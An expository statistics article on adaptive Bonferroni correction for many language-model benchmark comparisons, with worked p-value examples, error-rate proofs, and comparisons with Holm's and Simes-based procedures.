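# Adaptive Bonferroni correction for many AI benchmark comparisons, and when its estimate of true nulls fails

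## Why dozens of benchmark comparisons need a joint error rate

Adaptive Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding across many statistical tests. The ordinary Bonferroni correction divides the error level a researcher would accept for a single test, usually 5%, by the number of tests. The adaptive version divides it by an estimate of how many tests have no real difference to find. When that estimate is smaller than the total number of tests, the threshold is more lenient and more real differences pass. Whether the chance of a false finding stays within the accepted level depends on the estimate and on assumptions about the data that benchmark results may violate.

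Language-model evaluation routinely produces such families of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and developers publish scores on long lists of them. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) counted 40 rows of language benchmarks in the release of the model Qwen3.5 and 43 in that of Kimi K2.5. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities, compares one new model with five main baselines on 33 benchmarks, giving up to 165 pairs of scores. Its table shows the best score in each row in bold and has no standard errors. Some of the best scores lead by small margins, such as 25.0 against 24.2 on Harvey LAB and 90.3 against 89.2 on MLE-bench Lite.

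Some gaps in such tables are large enough that they are unlikely to be noise. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google calls its 31-billion-parameter model "significantly better across the board" than the older Gemma 3 27B, also without error bars, but the smallest gap between them in the main table of text benchmarks is 8.5 points. In the same table, the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B scores 43.4 on GPQA Diamond and Gemma 3 27B scores 42.4, a difference of two questions out of 198. Readers need a rule, applicable to a whole table, for distinguishing large gaps from those that could be noise.

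### One comparison, from item scores to a p-value

A comparison here means one test of whether a model and a baseline differ on one benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the recipe on which later work builds. Miller treats the n items of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of items that its makers could have written. Both models answer the same items. For each item i, subtract the baseline's score from the model's score to get a difference dᵢ. The average of these differences, d̄, is the gap that a results table shows. Its standard error, which measures how far the gap would typically move if the makers had drawn other items, is

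SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ).

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score, z = d̄/SE. If the two models are equally good and n is above roughly 100, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution and falls beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

Comparing two models item by item can substantially reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores. Suppose a model scores 70% and a baseline 67% on 1,000 items, with only the model right on 90 items and only the baseline right on 60. The paired standard error is 1.2 points and z is 2.46. A test that ignored the pairing would give a standard error of 2.1 points and a z of 1.44, because it would treat the difficulty that items share across models as noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 problems. Two models near 50%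 accuracy must differ by about 11 points to reach the usual significance threshold without pairing, and by about 8 with it. Also averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

The null hypothesis being tested is that there is no real difference between the model and the baseline on this benchmark. When that hypothesis is correct, the comparison is a true null. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy over the wider population of questions behind it, and a model can be ahead on the first without being ahead on the second. Miller's recipe and everything below concern the wider population, so a "real" difference here means a difference in accuracy over that population.

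A p-value converts the z-score into the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if there were no real difference. In the example, z = 2.46 gives p = 0.014. A p-value is valid if, when the null is true, its probability of falling at or below any number t is at most t. A true null therefore has at most a one in twenty chance of producing a valid p-value of 0.05 or less. The chance can be lower than t because tests on right-or-wrong scores can produce only certain p-values. Validity is an assumption about the test, and a wrong standard error, such as one that treats related items as independent, can violate it.

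The test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Miller calculated that, with plausible values for the spread of scores, a benchmark needs about 969 items to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time at the 5% level. Many benchmarks have fewer items, so they have low power to detect a gap that small even before any correction.

### What happens when there are forty

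Suppose that a model and its baseline are equally good on each of 40 benchmarks, and that the 40 p-values are independent. A test at the 0.05 level avoids a false claim on each benchmark with probability 0.95, and on all 40 with probability 0.95^40, or about 0.13. The chance of at least one false claim is therefore about 0.87, and the expected number of false claims is two. An author who reports only the benchmarks with p below 0.05 will usually have a difference to report, even though none exists.

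Miller's illustration has three benchmarks and two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH and trails by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on the multilingual MGSM. Only the MATH lead is significant, and Miller concludes that Dreadnought's apparent two-to-one win is an illusion. Miller tests each benchmark at 5% with no joint correction. If the models did not differ on any benchmark, three independent tests would give about a 14% chance of at least one false claim. That is tolerable, and the MATH result (z of about 3.6, computed) would pass a correction anyway. With 40 such tests the chance would be about 87%, which is too high to leave uncorrected.

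In practice, comparisons are seldom independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs at 0.05. The tests found at least one false difference in 19.2% of 2,000 runs. Six independent tests would have done so in 26.5%. The observed rate was lower because the pairs share models, so their errors tend to coincide. It was still nearly four times the intended 5%, and a Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4.2%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after.

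The quantity in that simulation is the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of declaring at least one true null a real difference. The family is the full set of comparisons that the error rate covers, and m is its size. A procedure controls the FWER at level α if it keeps the FWER at or below α for any mix of true nulls and real differences. *Multiple Testing*, a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, calls this strong control and sets aside weak control, which limits the FWER only when every comparison is a true null. Weak control is close to useless for model evaluation because a new model usually does beat an old baseline on some benchmarks, and readers want protection from false positives on the others.

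The analyst must choose which comparisons to correct for together, called the family, and this choice can change which differences are significant. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) used the published MMLU accuracies of nine models to test which neighbours in the ranking differ. There are eight neighbouring pairs, but Chandrahas corrected for all 36 possible pairs because a ranking implies a comparison between every two models. Three of the eight gaps were not significant after this correction, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tested alone, that gap has a p-value of about 0.03 (computed from the published accuracies), so it failed only because of the correction for other comparisons. The analysis is conservative in that Chandrahas could not pair the models' item-level scores, which were not public. A paired test might find some of the three gaps significant.

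*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a narrower family of comparisons, applying Bonferroni to the pairs of models within each benchmark column. This protects a reader who cares about one benchmark, but not one who scans across the columns for places where a model wins, because each column has its own 5% error allowance. When the question is which of these benchmarks show a difference between the new model and the baseline, the family has to include all the benchmarks.

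### The Bonferroni bound and its unused part

Bonferroni's rule is to declare a difference real only if its p-value is at most α/m. The proof takes three steps. Write m0 for the unknown number of true nulls in the family. A false claim requires that at least one of these m0 comparisons has a p-value at or below α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities; this is the union bound. And each separate probability is at most α/m, because the p-values are valid. Therefore

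FWER ≤ m0 × (α/m) = α × m0/m ≤ α.

The union bound holds however the p-values depend on one another. The guarantee therefore applies even though every comparison shares the same model and baseline, and even if benchmarks overlap in content. It requires valid p-values and a family of comparisons chosen before anyone looked at the results.

In general, Bonferroni's threshold of α/m cannot be raised without losing the guarantee that the error rate is at most α. The Chicago notes give an example in which the error rate is exactly α. The example divides the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal slices, draws one p-value uniformly from each slice, and assigns the values to the comparisons at random. Each comparison on its own then has a uniform p-value, as a true null should. Exactly one value lands in the lowest slice, and it falls at or below α/m with probability α. No other value can fall that low,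 so the union bound is exact, and any larger fixed threshold would raise the error rate above α. The example is artificial, but the error rate is also close to α when the p-values are independent. With 40 independent true nulls tested at 0.05/40, the FWER is 0.0488 (computed).

In both of these cases, m0 equals m. If only half of the comparisons are true nulls, the bound is α/2, so a researcher who asked for a 5% error rate gets a bound of 2.5%. Gontscharuk (2010), in *Asymptotic and Exact Results on FWER and FDR in Multiple Hypotheses Testing*, describes how someone who knew m0 could fix this by using the threshold α/m0 instead of α/m. By the same proof, the bound is then m0 × (α/m0) = α, again under any dependence. Statisticians call this the oracle Bonferroni test, because in practice nobody knows m0.

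Leaving part of the error allowance unused lowers power. In Miller's setting of 969 items and a 3-point gap, power was 80% at the 0.05 level. At 0.05/40 it drops to about 34%, and restoring it to 80% takes roughly 2,040 items (both figures computed from Miller's formula). Someone who corrects for 40 comparisons without adding items will miss most real gaps of that size, and part of the lost power comes from treating false nulls as if they were true.

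### An invented family of forty

The following example is invented. One model meets one baseline on 40 benchmarks, so m = 40, and α = 0.05. The p-values, sorted, are:

| Ranks | p-values |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0007, 0.001, 0.0014, 0.0016 |
| 11–20 | 0.0018, 0.0019, 0.004, 0.009, 0.015, 0.03, 0.045, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 |
| 21–30 | 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.45, 0.48, 0.52, 0.57 |
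| 31–40 | 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83, 0.88, 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 |

Without correction, 17 of the 40 comparisons pass at 0.05. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and 8 pass. Four more p-values fall between 0.0014 and 0.0019, small enough that anyone looking at a single benchmark would call the difference established. If we knew that 20 of the comparisons were true nulls, we could divide by 20 instead of 40. The threshold would rise to 0.0025 and all four would pass, for a total of 12. The exact number of true nulls hardly matters here, because dividing by any whole number from 13 to 26 gives the same total (computed).

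People disagree about what to do about those four. One approach, adaptive Bonferroni, is to estimate m0 from the data and divide the significance level by that estimate. P-values from true nulls are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, while those from real differences cluster near 0, so the number of large p-values helps estimate m0. The method's weakness is that the estimate is random. If it is too low in the same runs in which a true null happens to have a tiny p-value, the proof above no longer applies.

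A more cautious position is that a correction should not depend on an estimate. Some procedures improve on plain Bonferroni and keep its guarantee under any dependence. Their defenders doubt that the few extra findings gained by estimating m0 justify a new assumption.

Other statisticians would model the dependence between p-values. When p-values move together, the union bound can overstate the error even if every comparison is a true null, and modeling the dependence can correct for this. Another option is to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of true nulls among the differences declared real. The FDR is never higher than the FWER and usually lower, so controlling it instead permits more findings but means accepting that some of them may be false.

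## The case for estimating the number of true nulls

The number of large p-values gives a first guess at m0. A p-value from a true null is above 0.5 about half the time, while one from a large real difference almost never is. If 12 of 40 p-values exceed 0.5, a reasonable guess is that about 24 of the comparisons are true nulls.

Before a correction could use a guess at the number of true nulls, statisticians had to work out how to turn the guess into a number, how to allow for its randomness, and whether the error rate would still stay below α. They had good answers to the first question by 1982, but not to the last until 2009.

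### Reading the number off a plot

Schweder and Spjotvoll (1982), in *Plots of P-values to evaluate many tests simultaneously*, proposed plotting the number of p-values larger than p against 1 − p, for values of p between 0 and 1. A true null has a p-value above p with probability 1 − p, so the m0 true nulls contribute about m0(1 − p) to the count. When p is large enough, real differences contribute almost nothing, so the plot should start as a straight line through the origin with a slope that estimates m0. Further to the right, where p is small, real differences enter the count and the points rise above the line.

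Schweder and Spjotvoll's main example has 17 group means from an experiment, which give 136 pairwise comparisons. They drew the line by eye and read off a slope of about 25. Bonferroni would test each pair at α/136, or 0.00037 for α = 0.05. They proposed α/25, or 0.002, because only about 25 comparisons could produce a false claim.

The estimate also showed how many real differences the usual tests were missing. Even with no correction, 34 of the 136 p-values were above 0.05. Since only about 25 nulls were estimated to be true, several of those 34 comparisons were probably real differences that the tests lacked the power to detect. The strictest of the standard methods found no significant difference for 69 pairs.

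To gauge the error in reading the slope by eye, Schweder and Spjotvoll took a single point on the plot, p = 0.3. Eighteen p-values lay above it, which gives 18/0.7, or about 26 true nulls. They put the standard deviation of this estimate at about 3, after allowing for the correlation between pairs that share a mean. Two standard deviations above the estimate is 32, and they judged that using 32 instead of 25 would not change their conclusions much. They described the technique as "primarily intended for informal inference" and did not prove that testing at α/25 keeps the FWER at α.

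Hochberg and Benjamini (1990), in *More Powerful Procedures for Multiple Significance Testing*, estimated the number of true nulls, m0, by calculation instead of by eye. They sorted the values 1 − p from smallest to largest, so that the largest p-value comes first. With m0 true nulls, the i-th of these values should be near i/(m0 + 1), which again gives a line through the origin, now with slope 1/(m0 + 1). They fitted the line by least squares, first to a few points and then to more, and stopped when the fitted slope began to fall steadily. The estimate of m0 is 1/slope − 1. It tends to be too high, which makes the correction stricter than necessary.

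Hochberg and Benjamini tried this on two medical studies. One compared children with high and low lead levels on 12 tests of language and reaction time. Bonferroni's threshold was 0.05/12, about 0.004, and three differences passed. The fitted lines gave estimates of m0 between 4 and 5, which they rounded up to 5. This raised the threshold to 0.05/5, or 0.01, and a fourth difference passed, with a p-value of exactly 0.01.

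The second study, which is less reassuring, compared sober alcoholics with a control group on 22 measures of sleep. Twelve of the 22 p-values were above 0.05, but the largest was only 0.56, and no line through the origin fitted the points well. Hochberg and Benjamini took this as a sign that there might be no true nulls at all. They set the estimate at 3, which raised the threshold from 0.0023 to about 0.017 and made one more result significant. But the 22 measures came from the same sleepers, so their p-values may be correlated. Correlation could leave few p-values above 0.5 by chance even when many comparisons are true nulls, in which case dividing by 3 would be much too lenient.

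Hochberg and Benjamini's argument for error control covers only the case in which m0 is known. If there are exactly m0 true nulls, no set of more than m0 comparisons can consist entirely of true nulls, so a procedure need not guard against errors in larger sets. They then advised using an estimate of m0 when it "can be considered a good estimator", which they expected mostly in large families where each comparison is either null or substantially different from null. Because the estimate is random, using it in place of the known m0 needed its own proof. Sarkar, Guo and Finner (2012) write that the idea had been around for a long time before anyone formally answered whether it controls error (*On adaptive procedures controlling the familywise error rate*).

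### The plug-in estimate

The version that statisticians later proved valid uses one count instead of a fitted line. It resembles the single-point check that Schweder and Spjotvoll made at p = 0.3.

1. Choose a cut-off λ between 0 and 1 before seeing the p-values.
2. Count the p-values above λ and call the count W. Each true null has a probability of at least 1 − λ of landing there, so on average W is at least m0(1 − λ).
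3. Divide by 1 − λ. The result, W/(1 − λ), is on average at least m0. Any real difference with a p-value above λ makes it larger.
4. Add one to the count before dividing.

The plug-in estimate of m0 is therefore (W + 1)/(1 − λ). Adaptive Bonferroni rejects a comparison, meaning that it declares the difference real, when

p ≤ α / [(W + 1)/(1 − λ)] = α(1 − λ)/(W + 1).

Gontscharuk traces the added one to work on the false discovery rate by Storey and colleagues in 2004. Its most obvious use is to prevent division by zero. If no p-value lies above λ, then W = 0, and without the added one the estimate would be zero and the threshold infinite, so every comparison would pass. With the added one, the threshold cannot exceed α(1 − λ), which is 0.025 when λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05. The added one also biases the estimate slightly upward. If the true nulls have uniform p-values and no real difference has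 a p-value above λ, the estimate averages m0 + 1/(1 − λ), or m0 + 2 for λ = 0.5.

Schweder and Spjotvoll had already described the trade-off in choosing λ. With a low λ, more real differences have p-values above the cut-off, which makes the estimate too high. With a high λ, the estimate rests on few p-values, so each counts for more. For independent true nulls with uniform p-values, the variance of the estimate is m0λ/(1 − λ). If m0 is 20, its standard deviation is about 1.0 at λ = 0.05, 4.5 at λ = 0.5 and 8.9 at λ = 0.8 (computed).

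Schweder and Spjotvoll advised choosing a moderate λ from the part of the plot that looks straight. That was reasonable for informal use, but the proof below requires λ to be fixed before seeing the data. The conventional choice is 0.5. In *Adaptive FDR control under independence and dependence*, Blanchard and Roquain (2007) compared several estimates in simulations of procedures that control the false discovery rate, and found that λ = α worked best overall and that λ = 0.5 was very unstable when the p-values were dependent.

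An estimate that is too high reduces power but does not inflate the error rate. Such overestimates are likely with benchmarks because a new model and its baseline rarely have exactly equal accuracy. A gap of half a point on a benchmark of a few hundred items is a real difference, but its p-value can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so the comparison adds to the estimate much as a true null would. In Schweder and Spjotvoll's plots, these "almost true" nulls appear as a gradual bend instead of a clear break in the line. They bring adaptive Bonferroni closer to plain Bonferroni.

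### Working the example

In the invented family of 40 comparisons, twelve p-values lie above 0.5, from 0.52 to 0.98. With λ = 0.5, the plug-in estimate of the number of true nulls is (12 + 1)/0.5 = 26, so the threshold is 0.05/26, or 0.00192. The twelfth smallest p-value, 0.0019, is just below the threshold, and the thirteenth, 0.004, is above it. Adaptive Bonferroni therefore rejects 12 comparisons, four more than plain Bonferroni.

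Other cut-offs give the following results (all computed):

| Cut-off λ | p-values above λ | Plug-in estimate | Threshold | Comparisons rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23 | 25.3 | 0.00198 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 25.0 | 0.00200 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 26.0 | 0.00192 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 27.5 | 0.00182 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 30.0 | 0.00167 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 40.0 | 0.00125 | 8 |

The estimate barely changes between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. It increases at higher λ, mainly because the 1 added to the numerator contributes 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 at λ = 0.5, 5 at λ = 0.8 and 10 at λ = 0.9. Without this term, the estimates at these cut-offs would be 24, 25 and 30. At λ = 0.9 the adaptive method gains nothing over plain Bonferroni. An analyst who tried all six cut-offs and kept the most favourable could always report the largest number of findings, which is one reason to fix λ beforehand.

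Another version fixes a rank k in advance instead of a cut-off, and estimates m0 as (m − k + 1) divided by one minus the k-th smallest p-value. In the invented family, the 20th smallest p-value is 0.16, so k = 20 gives an estimate of 21/0.84 = 25 and again 12 rejections. Gontscharuk proves that this version also controls the FWER when the true nulls are independent, but prefers the fixed cut-off. If k is smaller than the number of real differences, the rank version can greatly overestimate m0.

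The calculation requires only the p-values. Hochberg and Benjamini saw this as an advantage for outside readers, who often lack the information to work out how the tests in a report are related. A reader with a table of 40 p-values can compute W and the threshold by hand, but cannot check from the table whether the assumptions of the proof hold.

### Why the error rate holds for independent true nulls

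The proof for plain Bonferroni does not carry over, because the threshold now depends on the same p-values that it is used to judge.

Guo and Sarkar (2016), in *Adaptive Controls of FWER and FDR Under Block Dependence*, give a short argument that allows p-values to depend on one another within groups. When each group contains one comparison, the argument proves the case assumed here, in which the true nulls have valid p-values that are independent of one another.

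**Remove the comparison's own effect on the threshold.** Pick one true null and call its p-value pᵢ. Let B be the number of other true nulls with p-values above λ. The count W includes all of these, and perhaps also comparison i and some false nulls, so W is at least B. The plug-in estimate is therefore at least (B + 1)/(1 − λ). Put differently, the estimate never falls when a p-value rises, so setting pᵢ and all the false nulls to zero can only make the threshold more lenient. If the procedure rejects comparison i, then

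pᵢ ≤ α(1 − λ)/(1 + B).

**Bound the probability of that event.** The right-hand side depends only on the other true nulls. Since pᵢ is independent of them and valid, its chance of falling at or below the right-hand side, for any given B, is at most the right-hand side itself. Averaging over B gives

P(reject comparison i) ≤ α(1 − λ) · E[1/(1 + B)].

**Work out the average.** If the p-values of the true nulls are uniform, each of the other m0 − 1 lands above λ with probability 1 − λ, independently of the rest. So B follows a binomial distribution with m0 − 1 trials and success probability 1 − λ. For such a B,

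E[1/(1 + B)] = (1 − λ^m0) / (m0(1 − λ)).

This follows from writing the average as a sum over the possible values of B. Each binomial probability divided by 1 + B equals the constant 1/(m0(1 − λ)) times the probability of B + 1 successes in m0 trials. The probabilities for m0 trials cover every number of successes except zero, which has probability λ^m0, so they add up to 1 − λ^m0. If the p-values are valid but tend to be larger than uniform ones, B tends to be larger, which can only make the average smaller.

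**Add up over the true nulls.** Each true null is wrongly rejected with probability at most α(1 − λ^m0)/m0. There are m0 of them, so by the union bound

FWER ≤ α(1 − λ^m0) < α.

The proof uses independence twice. The bound on the probability needs pᵢ to be independent of the other true nulls' p-values, so that knowing B doesn't change the probability that pᵢ is small. The average needs those other p-values to be independent of one another, so that B is binomial and seldom far below its mean. If the true nulls tend to have small p-values together, both steps can fail. B is then small in the same runs in which pᵢ is small, so the threshold is most lenient when it needs to be strict. The main question about the method is how far real benchmark comparisons depart from independence.

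The proof assumes nothing about the false nulls. Their p-values may depend in any way on one another and on those of the true nulls, because the first step removes them before independence is needed. Suppose a model beats its baseline on eight coding benchmarks with heavily overlapping problems. The overlap does not affect the guarantee if all eight differences are real, but it would matter if the model and baseline were equally good on those benchmarks.

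The proof also explains why the added one is about the right size. Setting pᵢ aside leaves m0 − 1 true nulls to count, so B is too small by 1 − λ on average. Adding only 1 − λ would make the estimate correct on average, but the threshold would still be too high on average. This is because the threshold depends on one divided by the estimate, so an underestimate raises it by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. With the added one, the average of one over the estimate is (1 − λ^m0)/m0 in the case the proof considers, which is just below the 1/m0 that the oracle test would use.

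### The exact error rate in the worst case

Finner and Gontscharuk (2009), in *Controlling the familywise error rate with plug-in estimator*, gave a different proof that the procedure controls the familywise error rate when the true nulls are independent. They identified the case in which the procedure makes the most errors and calculated the exact error rate for that case. Gontscharuk's later thesis gives the details.

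In the worst case, every false null has a p-value of zero and the true nulls have independent uniform p-values. The estimate never falls when a p-value rises, and false nulls with a p-value of zero add nothing to W, so they make the estimate as low and the threshold as lenient as they can. Statisticians call this the least favourable configuration. For benchmarks, this means a new model beats the baseline overwhelmingly on some benchmarks and ties with it on the rest. If the procedure controls the FWER in this case, it also does so for any weaker pattern of real differences.

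To calculate the error rate, let s be the number of true nulls with p-values at or below λ. The other m0 − s lie above λ, so W = m0 − s and the threshold is

c(s) = α(1 − λ)/(m0 − s + 1).

The procedure makes no false claim if all s of the smaller p-values lie between c(s) and λ. Adding up the probabilities of this over all values of s, and subtracting the total from one, gives

FWER = 1 − Σ C(m0, s) (1 − λ)^(m0 − s) (λ − c(s))^s,

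where the sum runs from s = 0 to m0 and C(m0, s) is the number of ways to choose which s true nulls fall at or below λ. The total number of comparisons m does not appear. In this worst case, 20 true nulls produce the same error rate in a family of 40 as in a family of 400.

An example with two true nulls shows the effect of adding one to the count in the estimate. Take m = m0 = 2, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, and first leave out the added one. With probability 0.25, both p-values are at or below 0.5, so the estimate is zero and the procedure rejects both comparisons. With probability 0.5, exactly one p-value is above 0.5, so the estimate is 1/0.5 = 2 and the threshold is 0.025. The smaller p-value is at or below that threshold in one of twenty such cases, which contributes 0.025 to the FWER. The FWER is therefore 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275 (computed), more than five times the intended level.

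With the one put back in the estimate, the FWER is 0.037 (computed). If both p-values are at or below 0.5, the estimate is 2 and the threshold is 0.025. At least one then passes with probability 0.0975, which adds 0.0244 to the FWER. If exactly one is above 0.5, the estimate is 4 and the threshold is 0.0125, which adds 0.0125. If both are above 0.5, nothing passes with or without the one.

In larger families, the chance that every true null has a p-value below λ is negligible, but leaving out the added one still inflates the FWER slightly. With 20 true nulls and λ = 0.5, the worst-case FWER without it is about 0.054 (computed). Gontscharuk also looked for the smallest constant that would work in place of one, which is about 0.87 for λ = 0.5, α = 0.05 and up to 200 true nulls. Using one is simpler and barely reduces power.

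With the added one, the procedure uses nearly the whole error allowance. In the worst case with λ = 0.5, the FWER is 0.047 for 5 true nulls and 0.048 for 10 (computed). Gontscharuk shows that it approaches 1 − e^(−α), or 0.0488, as the number of true nulls grows. When many differences are real and large, adaptive Bonferroni therefore recovers almost all of the allowance that plain Bonferroni leaves unused. It recovers less when the real differences are smaller.

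The exact formula holds only if the threshold never exceeds λ. With one added to the count in the estimate, this requires λ to be at least α/(1 + α), or about 0.048 for α = 0.05, so even the lowest cut-off in the table above is high enough. The guarantee does not need this condition, because the bound in the previous proof holds for any λ between 0 and 1.

### What Guo proved

Guo (2009), in *A note on adaptive Bonferroni and Holm procedures under dependence*, independently reached a similar result in the same year. Guo simplified Hochberg and Benjamini's procedures and proved that the adaptive Bonferroni version controls the FWER in finite samples, meaning for any number of comparisons. Gontscharuk notes that Guo did not need the restriction on λ because the proof used an upper bound instead of an exact error formula.

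The title of Guo's 2009 paper suggests more protection against dependence than the result provides. Guo assumed what the paper calls a conditional dependence model. Wu (2008), in *On false discovery control under dependence*, had introduced a model of that name, which allows dependence between the null hypotheses themselves. For example, whether an AI model truly ties with its baseline on one mathematics benchmark may be related to whether it truly ties on another. If Guo's model is of the same kind, the result does not cover noise that makes several p-values small together. The same Guo, writing later with Sarkar, describes the 2009 result more narrowly than its title does, citing it among those that establish control "under independence of the p-values". The word "dependence" in the title therefore does not justify using adaptive Bonferroni on correlated benchmark results.

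Sarkar, Guo and Finner later proved control for a larger class of estimates under weaker assumptions about the distribution of the p-values. They also found in simulations that some of these estimates do better than the original under certain kinds of positive dependence.

### Why the step-down version fails

One way to try to improve adaptive Bonferroni further is to test in steps. A step-down procedure tests the p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. In Holm's procedure, the best known, the threshold is α divided by the number of comparisons not yet rejected, so it becomes more lenient after each rejection. Hochberg and Benjamini proposed a step-down procedure that also uses an estimate of m0. Guo later studied a simplified version, but the proof for it gives only approximate control.

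At each step, the version that Gontscharuk analyses uses either Holm's threshold or α divided by the plug-in estimate, whichever is more lenient. Its FWER is about 0.055 when it tests three hypotheses, all true nulls, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05.

The excess is small, but its cause is instructive. When all three comparisons are true nulls, a false claim occurs if the smallest p-value passes the first step. Holm's threshold at that step is 0.05/3, or 0.0167. The adaptive threshold depends on how many of the three p-values are above 0.5 (computed):

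| p-values above 0.5 | Adaptive threshold | More lenient of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0250 |

Adaptive Bonferroni is stricter than plain Bonferroni in the first three rows and more lenient in the last. The stricter rows offset the lenient one, and the overall FWER is 0.043 (computed). The step-down version uses the more lenient of the two thresholds in every row, so it is never stricter than plain Bonferroni and has no stricter rows to offset the last one.

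The same calculation rules out capping the plug-in estimate at m, which many analysts would consider harmless. With few real differences, the estimate is often larger than m. If all 40 comparisons in a family are independent true nulls and λ = 0.5, this happens in about 56% of cases (computed). Capping the estimate means using whichever of the plain and adaptive thresholds is more lenient. For three true nulls, this gives the FWER of 0.055 in the right-hand column above. An analyst who has chosen adaptive Bonferroni therefore has to accept the stricter threshold when the estimate exceeds m, even if that means dividing α by 42 for 40 comparisons.

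Adding a larger constant to the count can repair the step-down version. For λ = 0.5 and up to 300 true nulls, Gontscharuk finds that the constant must be about 2.77 instead of 1. It increases with λ, reaching about 3.75 at λ = 0.8. A larger constant raises the estimate and lowers the threshold, so the repaired procedure can reject fewer comparisons than single-step adaptive Bonferroni. In the invented family, the estimate becomes (12 + 2.77)/0.5, or about 29.5, and the repaired procedure rejects 10 comparisons, compared with 12 for the single-step version (computed). The unrepaired step-down version also rejects only 12, despite its excessive error rate.

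Finner and Gontscharuk do not recommend step-down procedures with a plug-in estimate, although the excess disappears as the number of true nulls grows. Sarkar, Guo and Finner also proved control for other adaptive step-down procedures only in that limit. *Adaptive multiple testing procedures under positive dependence*, by Guo and Sarkar, presents new adaptive versions of Holm's procedure that control the FWER in families of any size under some common kinds of positive dependence. These versions are constructed differently, and their proofs do not apply to a procedure that simply inserts the plug-in estimate into Holm's steps.

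## The case for corrections that need no estimate

Holm's procedure adapts to the data without a plug-in estimate of the number of true nulls, because its divisor falls with each rejection. The case for Holm and related procedures is that they recover much of the power that plain Bonferroni loses, without assuming that the true nulls are independent.

### Holm's procedure

Holm's method compares the k-th smallest p-value with α/(m − k + 1) and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the invented family, the eight comparisons that pass Bonferroni also pass Holm. The ninth p-value, 0.0014, is below 0.05/32 = 0.00156, and the tenth, 0.0016, is just below 0.05/31 = 0.00161. The eleventh, 0.0018, is above 0.05/30 = 0.00167, so testing stops there. Holm therefore rejects the null for 10 comparisons, two more than Bonferroni and two fewer than adaptive Bonferroni.

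Hemerik's textbook *Multiple Testing* (2026) gives a short proof that Holm controls the FWER under any dependence. By the union bound, the probability that any of the m0 true nulls has a p-value at or below α/m0 is at most α. Suppose none does. Until Holm rejects its first true null, it has rejected only false nulls, so at least m0 comparisons remain and the threshold is at most α/m0. The p-value of every true null is above that threshold, so Holm rejects none of them.

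The divisor in Holm's procedure is random, like the plug-in estimate, but this doesn't weaken Holm's error guarantee, because the procedure makes no false claims whenever a single event of probability at least 1 − α occurs. The proof doesn't depend on how the divisor and the p-values vary together.

If all the real differences are overwhelming, Holm rejects all their nulls and then tests the rest at α/m0, as the oracle test would. With 20 independent true nulls, its FWER is then 0.0488 (computed), nearly the whole error allowance. Adaptive Bonferroni then has no advantage, since its estimate averages slightly more than m0. Its advantage over Holm comes from real differences of moderate size. Five p-values in the invented family lie between 0.004 and 0.045. These are too large for Holm to reject, so they stay in its divisor as possible true nulls. The plug-in estimate leaves them out because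 they are below 0.5.

Holm's gain over Bonferroni is often small or zero. Hemerik tested 279 predictors of house prices, and both procedures rejected 36. After those rejections, Holm's divisor had fallen only from 279 to 243, which was not enough for the next p-value to pass. In a test of 4,088 genes, both rejected 53. Still, Holm never rejects fewer comparisons than Bonferroni and needs no further assumption, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants to know which differences are real. Bonferroni's practical advantage is that it corresponds to a simple set of confidence intervals, one for each gap at level 1 − α/m, which all contain their true gaps at once with probability at least 1 − α. Most other corrections have no such counterpart.

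### The Simes inequality

Two further procedures, Hochberg's and Hommel's, can reject more than Holm's, but they require assumptions about how the p-values depend on one another. This requirement comes from a test that Simes published in 1986 for whether all k comparisons in a set are true nulls. The test compares the smallest p-value with α/k, the second smallest with 2α/k, and so on up to the largest, which it compares with α. If any p-value is at or below its threshold, the conclusion is that the set contains at least one real difference. Bonferroni's version of this test uses only the smallest p-value.

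The Simes inequality states that this test has a false-alarm probability of at most α when every comparison in the set is a true null. For independent uniform p-values, the probability is exactly α. With two p-values, for example, the smaller is at or below α/2 with probability α − α²/4. The test also rejects if both lie between α/2 and α, which has probability α²/4, and the two probabilities add up to α.

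Simes conjectured that the inequality also holds under positive dependence. *On the Simes inequality and its generalization* (2008) recounts that Sarkar later proved this for a class of distributions with a strong form of positive dependence, called multivariate total positivity of order two. *Generalizing Simes' test and Hochberg's stepup procedure* (2008) notes that the class covers both one-sided and two-sided tests in balanced designs that compare several groups with one control. A table that compares many models with one shared baseline has a similar layout, but it may lack the equal correlations of a balanced design.

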